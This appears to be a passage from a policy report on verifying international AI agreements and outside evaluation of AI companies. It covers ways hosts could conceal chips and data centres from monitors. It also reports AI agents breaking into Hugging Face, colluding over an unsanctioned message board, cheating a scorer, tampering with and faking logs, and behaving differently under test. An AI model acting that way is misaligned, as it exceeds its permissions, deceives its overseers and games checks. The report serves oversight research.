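$$U = M - X - D - S,$$

where $U$ is the number of unexplained chips, $M$ the number the host has made or lawfully imported, $X$ the number it has exported, $D$ the number monitors have counted in declared data centres, and $S$ the number scrapped. Suppose a host has made or imported five million chips, exported 500,000, declared 4.2 million and scrapped 250,000. That leaves 50,000 unexplained. But if the figure for $M$ could be 2% too high or too low, the true remainder could be anything from zero to 150,000. The host may be hiding nothing, or it may be hiding enough chips for a very large training run.

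The error also grows with the stock of chips. One per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, and it would be about 400,000 if the stock doubled.

Iraq's missing anthrax presented the same difficulty, but chips are separate objects with serial numbers. A monitor with a complete list of those numbers could identify the 50,000 missing chips and ask where each one went, instead of subtracting one large total from another. An obvious way to cheat would then be to overstate how many chips had been scrapped. A host that scrapped 150,000 chips and claimed 250,000 could secretly keep 100,000, unless monitors saw every broken chip before it was destroyed. The list would be least reliable for chips that changed hands several times before anyone started tracking them.

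### Searching for the building

A large data centre is hard to disguise from satellites because of its cooling equipment. Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The difference reflects what is visible from above. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing capacity as one of Nvidia's H100 chips provides.)

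| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Known data centres at or above this power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of 2,000 square metres | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between the other two rows |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

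The 10-megawatt limit comes from one small test, and intelligence agencies may do better. But some proposals would need to cover far smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures still show only the outside of a building, and the host can close its airspace.

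Electricity records could reveal a building with a high, steady load. But the host's utilities hold those records, and a hidden site could run on its own generators. Legitimate sites also have steady loads, including 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. The simulation by Kimpson, Baker and Graham gives such a rate for a meter on one building, but not for a search through a country's electricity records.

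All these limits assume that the host isn't trying to hide the site. If it is, *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out that even a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could stay hidden, though it describes this as difficult.

### Under the sea, or in a mine

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine an extreme form of concealment, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, almost all of which would end up as heat in the water. The resulting rise in temperature is roughly

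$$\Delta T=\frac{P}{c\,v\,w\,h}.$$

Here $P$ is the heat output, $c$ the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree (about four million joules), $v$ the speed of the current, $w$ the width of the cluster and $h$ the depth to which the heat mixes. For a heat output of 200 megawatts, a width of 100 metres, a mixing depth of 10 metres and a current of 0.17 metres a second, the water warms by about 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster, so satellites probably wouldn't detect the warming. In a calm lake, the rise could be as much as 2.4°C.

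Microphones in the water might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. Territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast, so the monitor would probably need sensors inside them. Ships, pumps and wind farms hum at the same frequency, so to confirm the source, the monitor would have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar over the site, which an alert host could detect.

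The host would have more trouble building and maintaining the site unseen. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site would need. Monitors can track those ships and watch the few shipyards able to build the pressure hulls. Repair visits could also expose the site. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a training run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. A state could install spare equipment to reduce the visits, at great expense.

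Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine, or a building disguised as an ordinary factory, would be a more likely hiding place. Technicians could drive to work there, and the chips could arrive in ordinary lorries. The best time to detect either kind of site is during construction, but only if monitors are already watching. They would miss the construction of any site finished before the agreement began.

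### Builders, insiders and visits

Suppliers of transformers, chillers and networking equipment can sometimes provide leads that satellites can't, because a host can hide its own purchases more easily than a foreign company's sales. But the same equipment goes to hospitals, factories and legitimate data centres, so an order usually only gives monitors another address to check. Planning permits and company documents can also point monitors to sites, but the host can keep both secret for a government project.

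An agreement could let inspectors into any large new building with a suspicious amount of power and cooling before the owner installs computers. This would be one of the less threatening forms of access, because the building would not yet contain models or customer data. The main weakness is that a host could convert an existing factory instead.

Insiders may be the best hope of finding a small site. Suppose each of the 200 people who know about a site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

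$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%.$$

With 20 people it falls to 18%. Governments don't choose staff for secret projects at random and can threaten their families, so the real chances could be much lower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also recommends interviewing personnel, but rates both methods' effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how loyal the host's accomplices are and how well they lie. As with the defectors from Iraq, the most useful informant would be one who could identify a building.

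Inspectors can then visit the site to check the lead, but the host may refuse or use the notice period to remove evidence. Five days can pass before a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention begins. In that time, a host could probably move 10,000 chips, because they would fit into about 1,250 ordinary AI servers, but it would have trouble removing a 10-megawatt power supply and the matching cooling equipment. If the site were a container holding 100 chips, the host could drive the container away.

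### Following exported chips

American export controls are a real-world test of whether outsiders can track chips in other countries. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Officials from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can visit a foreign buyer before a sale or after delivery, but they need the cooperation of the buyer's government. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, the bureau can restrict the buyer's access to American goods. After another 60 days, it can cut off most controlled exports to that buyer.

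In the early 2020s the bureau made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year worldwide, covering every kind of controlled product. Even if all of them had been for AI chips, each visit would have shown only what was there that day. Ansari points out that the controls rely on someone being able to verify where the chips are and how buyers use them, but provide no way to do it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the known and suspected cases of chip diversion. In the largest, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company, which sent them on towards China. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 80,000 chips. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, and the case is still unproven.

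The second-largest case is close to a chip balance in practice. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 chips would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the hypothetical undersea cluster that Teague and colleagues describe. Comparing imports with a physical count exposed a gap that neither record would have revealed alone. The gap does not show that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have.

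Visits by the manufacturer have not always prevented diversion. One broker's $120 million chip order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit from Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the total, Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It uses a middle value of about 25%, based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected, with a range from 10% to 80%. If investigators confirmed that 150,000 H100-equivalents had reached China, the estimated total would be about 190,000 at an 80% detection rate and 1.5 million at 10%.

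Epoch AI also estimates the total by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling smuggled chips is legal there, so reporters can find the dealers. Combining the two methods gives 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between the methods is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses about what nobody observed. Epoch AI notes that averaging the two estimates narrowed the range.

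According to Epoch AI, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Monitors of an AI agreement would want a smaller margin of error.

### Chips that report where they are

A chip could help by proving its own location. A trusted server sends it a question, and the chip signs the answer with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes $t$ seconds to come back, the chip can be no farther away than

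$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is now the speed of light. A reply to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds would put the chip less than 750 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The host can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but it can't make the chip seem closer.

The weak point is the secret key, because anyone who extracted it could use a small device in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips would therefore probably need better protection against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure mechanisms inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

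Simpler location checks already exist. In December 2025, Nvidia described software that lets customers check where their chips are. Because installation is optional, the software can help honest owners but does little to catch smugglers. A US congressional committee has urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for export-controlled chips. The governments of countries that import the chips may object. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the company's H20 chips could contain tracking features or other back doors.

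Even a compulsory system would detect missing chips only indirectly, because a smuggler can keep a chip offline. The monitor would know that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it was. Export controls are also meant to check more than location. Chinese companies can often legally rent chips in other countries, so a chip may be where it is supposed to be while a customer elsewhere decides what it computes.

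### How much could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* uses subtraction to estimate a loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. About 4.5 million of the 20.2 million chips have no identified owner in Epoch AI's data, apart from 1.12 million attributed to China as a whole. The paper assumes that investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its Plan A describes a deal in which the United States and China move almost all AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and others could be traced through customer records. That would leave about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips unaccounted for.

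The group's more detailed estimate, given as an 80% range, is that a Chinese diversion effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. It assumes that the effort starts a year before the deal and that both governments are competent. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

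The low end looks ambitious given the smuggling figures. Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips was already about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where the Chinese government could find them if it wanted to honour the deal. But if it wanted to cheat, chips with no sales record would be the obvious ones to keep. In Plan A's favour, the stock is growing so fast that 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.3% of the 2029 total.

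Plan A doesn't require the hidden share to be zero. It assumes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while monitored projects use about 100 million for AI research. With 1/200 of the computing capacity, the secret project should progress much more slowly, as long as it can't obtain the others' research methods. Monitors would then have to keep the hidden share small rather than eliminate it, much as Rusk wanted any undetected nuclear test to be too small to shift the military balance. But this works only if the monitored projects stay far ahead. If the agreement is meant to stop everyone at a fixed level, 500,000 H100-equivalents could be enough to exceed that level.

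### Why delay makes it harder

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to track AI chips before they decide they need it. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is still in relatively few large data centres. As chips spread, more will reach owners with poor records or governments that refuse to take part. A government that expects a ban might also stockpile chips years in advance, which would undermine Plan A's assumption that the diversion starts only one year beforehand.

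Military data centres are especially hard to check because a government may keep AI chips at secret bases for reasons unrelated to any violation, and refuse to let a rival count them. It may also be unable to prove that a base contains no chips without revealing what it does contain, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three to 60 every year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. A training run of the same length would need only 10,000 chips after about two years at the slow rate, or seven months at the fast one. That is roughly the limit for satellites in Clymer's test. Dividing the work among several small sites could bring each site below the limit sooner.

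Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because production is so concentrated, and he classifies a failure to track either as difficult but not impossible to reverse. This is a good argument for recording serial numbers and first buyers now, even without an agreement. Old chips also wear out and matter less as newer ones become faster, so if a government started early, the untracked chips would become less of a problem over time. Falling computing requirements, which a chip register cannot prevent, could cancel out that advantage.

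### Inspections triggered by data

Even good evidence of a hidden site is of little use if nobody will ask for an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. Their proposal came from a research event in April 2026, where they studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

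Researchers found that two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and on inspectors from an international organisation 5% of the time. Treaties with more members used international inspectors 47% of the time. International inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national ones. The researchers conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, which would continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

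The counts record only what negotiators chose, so they can't show that an international inspectorate catches more violations. They are also a poor guide to a deal between only the United States and China, since almost every two-party treaty in the data used the parties' own inspectors. The researchers themselves see a problem with recruitment, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 or more.

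The automatic trigger does address a weakness exposed in Syria, where no government used its right to request a challenge inspection. Because a formula would trigger the visit, no government would lose credibility if inspectors found nothing.

But the formula would raise many false alarms. Suppose it screens 20,000 data centres every month and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Inspecting every flagged site would then mean about 200 needless inspections a month, or 2,400 a year. For comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, and the OPCW has about 100 inspectors. If three of the data centres were cheating and the formula flagged all three, only about one alarm in 68 would be correct. The inspectorate could first ask the host for an explanation and visit only if the explanation was unconvincing, but that would give a guilty host time to prepare.

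A host that knew the formula could also keep its hidden site just below the threshold, or set off alarms elsewhere to keep inspectors busy. Some random inspections would make both tactics riskier. The larger problem is that the host would supply much of the data. A secret site with its own generators and smuggled chips might not appear in the electricity or export records, so the trigger would work best on buildings the monitor already knew about. Satellite images and manufacturers' sales records are more useful because the host doesn't control them.

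A party that controls a site can refuse an inspection even after it has been triggered. North Korea refused special inspections in 1993, even though the request came from the IAEA rather than a rival government.

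## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Governments have not yet let a rival check what runs in their data centres, but AI companies already let outsiders examine some of their work. The company is the host in this case, since it controls the chips, keeps the records and employs the people who know what happened. The monitors, usually called evaluators, are mostly small nonprofits. METR, for example, tests what AI models can do without human help, and Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. So far, evaluators have mostly seen what the companies agreed to show them.

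### Tests before release

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. By default, these evaluators get the version OpenAI intends to release, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For some tests, OpenAI also provides a version with fewer safeguards or lets evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering.

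The version of the model being tested matters because tests with the safeguards on show what an ordinary user could get it to do, while tests with them off show what a thief or a user who got round the safeguards could do. Groups testing GPT-5's hacking and biology skills tried both.

Evaluators also need to know whether their results are misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident in its results, but they were OpenAI's own statements, and a dishonest company could have given the same answers.

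Unlike a missile under inspection, a model may behave differently during a test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that research by Apollo and OpenAI has shown this. Reading the model's chain of thought helps evaluators detect it. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged it unlikely that the model was underperforming on purpose, though the review also found many instances of cheating.

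The company could also train a model to pass a test if it knew the questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes confidential tests that guard against this and quotes Google DeepMind researchers' assurance that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". In one biosecurity test, the secure computation took just over a minute.

The larger weakness is that pre-release tests miss models that a company uses only internally. METR tried to fill this gap in early 2026, when four companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a release is due.

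As part of the same work, a METR tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic on a task closer to inspecting the company than to testing a product. He had to imagine that he was an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and work out how to start an unauthorised AI operation without getting caught, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it.

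OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, though the original plan was two days at the end of July (METR 2026). In their first report, the investigators asked how OpenAI had put together the sets of transcripts it gave them, and OpenAI invited them back in early August to clarify this. In their second report, they noted that the transcripts were incomplete, so OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a broader set.

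OpenAI therefore selected the records, and the investigators got more by pointing out what was missing. This probably worked because OpenAI wanted a report that outsiders would believe. The investigators still couldn't independently confirm that the records were complete, because they could suspect a gap only if the transcripts they already had suggested one.

The investigators still found plenty that embarrassed OpenAI, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the main results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym problem. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Redwood Research reports that about 7% of the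 transcripts the investigators evaluated contained passages that agents had successfully faked, all on a small scale. The agents under investigation had therefore falsified some of the records themselves, whereas monitors in Iraq and North Korea had to worry about the host doing so.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Critics in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained that none of the investigators' seven questions covered whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could read what the agents had written and done, but they could not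 rerun the main model under slightly different conditions to find out why the agents had acted that way.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied on AI for much of the analysis. OpenAI paid for the computing, which cost about $400,000. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-sounding description. The AI that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The investigators saw no evidence that either was deliberately covering for the agent. But Greenblatt wrote that such analyses were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent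 at all* (2026).

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they had flagged, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That assurance is useful, but it covers only the week they studied. In November, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If his count is right, outsiders have investigated a very small part of the problem.

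METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Evaluators could choose from this log, so the company would no longer decide alone which incident, and which week of it, they examined. But the company would write the log, so it would leave out anything the company had missed or hidden.

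### What the companies promised in September

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. They would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and uses its models. On 12 September, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same "employee-like access".

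GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published later that month, explains why this could reveal more than a test. Much of the risk now comes from how companies use AI internally, which nobody can learn by questioning a model. The paper recommends that evaluators examine how companies monitor their AI agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models' aims match their developers'. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

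Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other business with an AI company should evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

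OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access to agreed models and periods and to staff whom OpenAI approves |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Freedom to set priorities within that run; a second study of monitoring is still under negotiation |
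| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The evaluators will have more access than outsiders had before. Apollo will see training data and records of what the training rewarded, and can question versions of a model saved partway through training. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards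 for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This may be the most important omission. The evaluators will study how models behave and how well OpenAI's tests and monitoring work, but they could do all of this thoroughly and still not know whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

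### Secrets and findings

The companies have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator who learns how OpenAI trains its models could be working at a competitor a few months later, and METR has worked with four companies at once. A detailed account of what a model can hack might help criminals, and each extra person with access to an unreleased model makes a leak more likely. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between verification and security therefore applies to business rivals as well as to armies.

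But restrictions can protect a company's secrets without letting it steer the findings. Transluce's staff will work on site, on OpenAI's devices, and OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Even in nuclear inspection, a state can reject individual IAEA inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023. OpenAI's measures make it harder to carry secrets out of the building without limiting what an evaluator may investigate.

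OpenAI's control over which employees Apollo can interview is harder to defend. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to add people, but the employee most worth hearing from may not want the company to know they are talking. Once the evaluators have signed a confidentiality agreement, this rule seems to protect the company from its own staff more than it protects trade secrets.

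The rule also follows a dispute over how employees communicate with outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. It said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, but Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would hamper the evaluators either way.

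The terms on publication have improved. The sample contracts that OpenAI published in 2025 kept even their own terms confidential and required evaluators to get written approval before publishing. Under the new agreements, OpenAI can still ask for redactions, but not simply because it dislikes a finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. Transluce will list what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

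Under an unusual arrangement, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, much as everyone could see that North Korea would not open its waste sites, but they wouldn't know what the employee had said.

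Transluce can challenge a refusal, but only within OpenAI. A dispute goes first to Transluce's contact there, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings, including the results on internal-only models that Transluce may not publish. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but nobody outside can overrule it.

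### Who pays the evaluator

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators and says payment never depends on the result. Some decline the money. Transluce, for example, is taking none for its pilot, although OpenAI will pay for the computing. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company, because it can't do its work without access. An evaluator that angers an AI company may not be invited back, whereas an IAEA inspector whose report angers a government keeps the job.

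Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious problem, and that a company without one would get a clean report 95% of the time. If an independent evaluator would miss or play down a real problem 20% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem to about 17%. If dependence on the company raised the evaluator's failure rate to 60%, a clean report would lower that chance only to about 39%, even though the report might read exactly the same.

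For the same reason, a critical report from a dependent evaluator is quite persuasive, and the METR and Redwood report was critical. This suggests that evaluators who value their reputations can resist pressure over what they write. But OpenAI had decided in advance what they could examine, and the report is weaker evidence about what was left out. At least in this case, depending on the company to choose the subject is more worrying than depending on it for payment.

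Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call independent, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its work looks more like contract work than an audit, though it may well make the models safer.

### What the law can compel

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from companies that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual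 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal.

An evaluator appointed under the Act would therefore not depend on the company's goodwill. But the Act does not cover research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, so it is strongest for released models, which outsiders can already test fairly well. The prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for sale, so the Commission would probably have had trouble demanding access to it.

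According to Apollo Research (2026), the EU's code of practice for these models also requires companies that follow it to conduct their own evaluations with scientific rigour, reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, and leave a safety margin for what they may have missed. The Commission can judge those evaluations against these requirements.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit requirement is weaker than the EU's power to evaluate models directly if the company can choose its auditor and negotiate the scope, as companies usually do for financial audits. It would still make it harder for companies to avoid audits altogether.

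The accord that President Trump presented at the White House in late September 2026 encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies signed it, and OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of keeping that commitment. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that hired no auditor, or showed one very little, would risk criticism but no legal penalty. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, also depends on the companies' agreement.

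California's lawsuit could get more internal information from OpenAI than any of the four pilots. In an American civil case, a court can order a company to hand over relevant documents, including internal messages, and make employees testify under oath with or without the company's approval. If OpenAI refused, the court could penalise it. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and can take years, and a judge may keep much of the evidence from the public to protect the same trade secrets.
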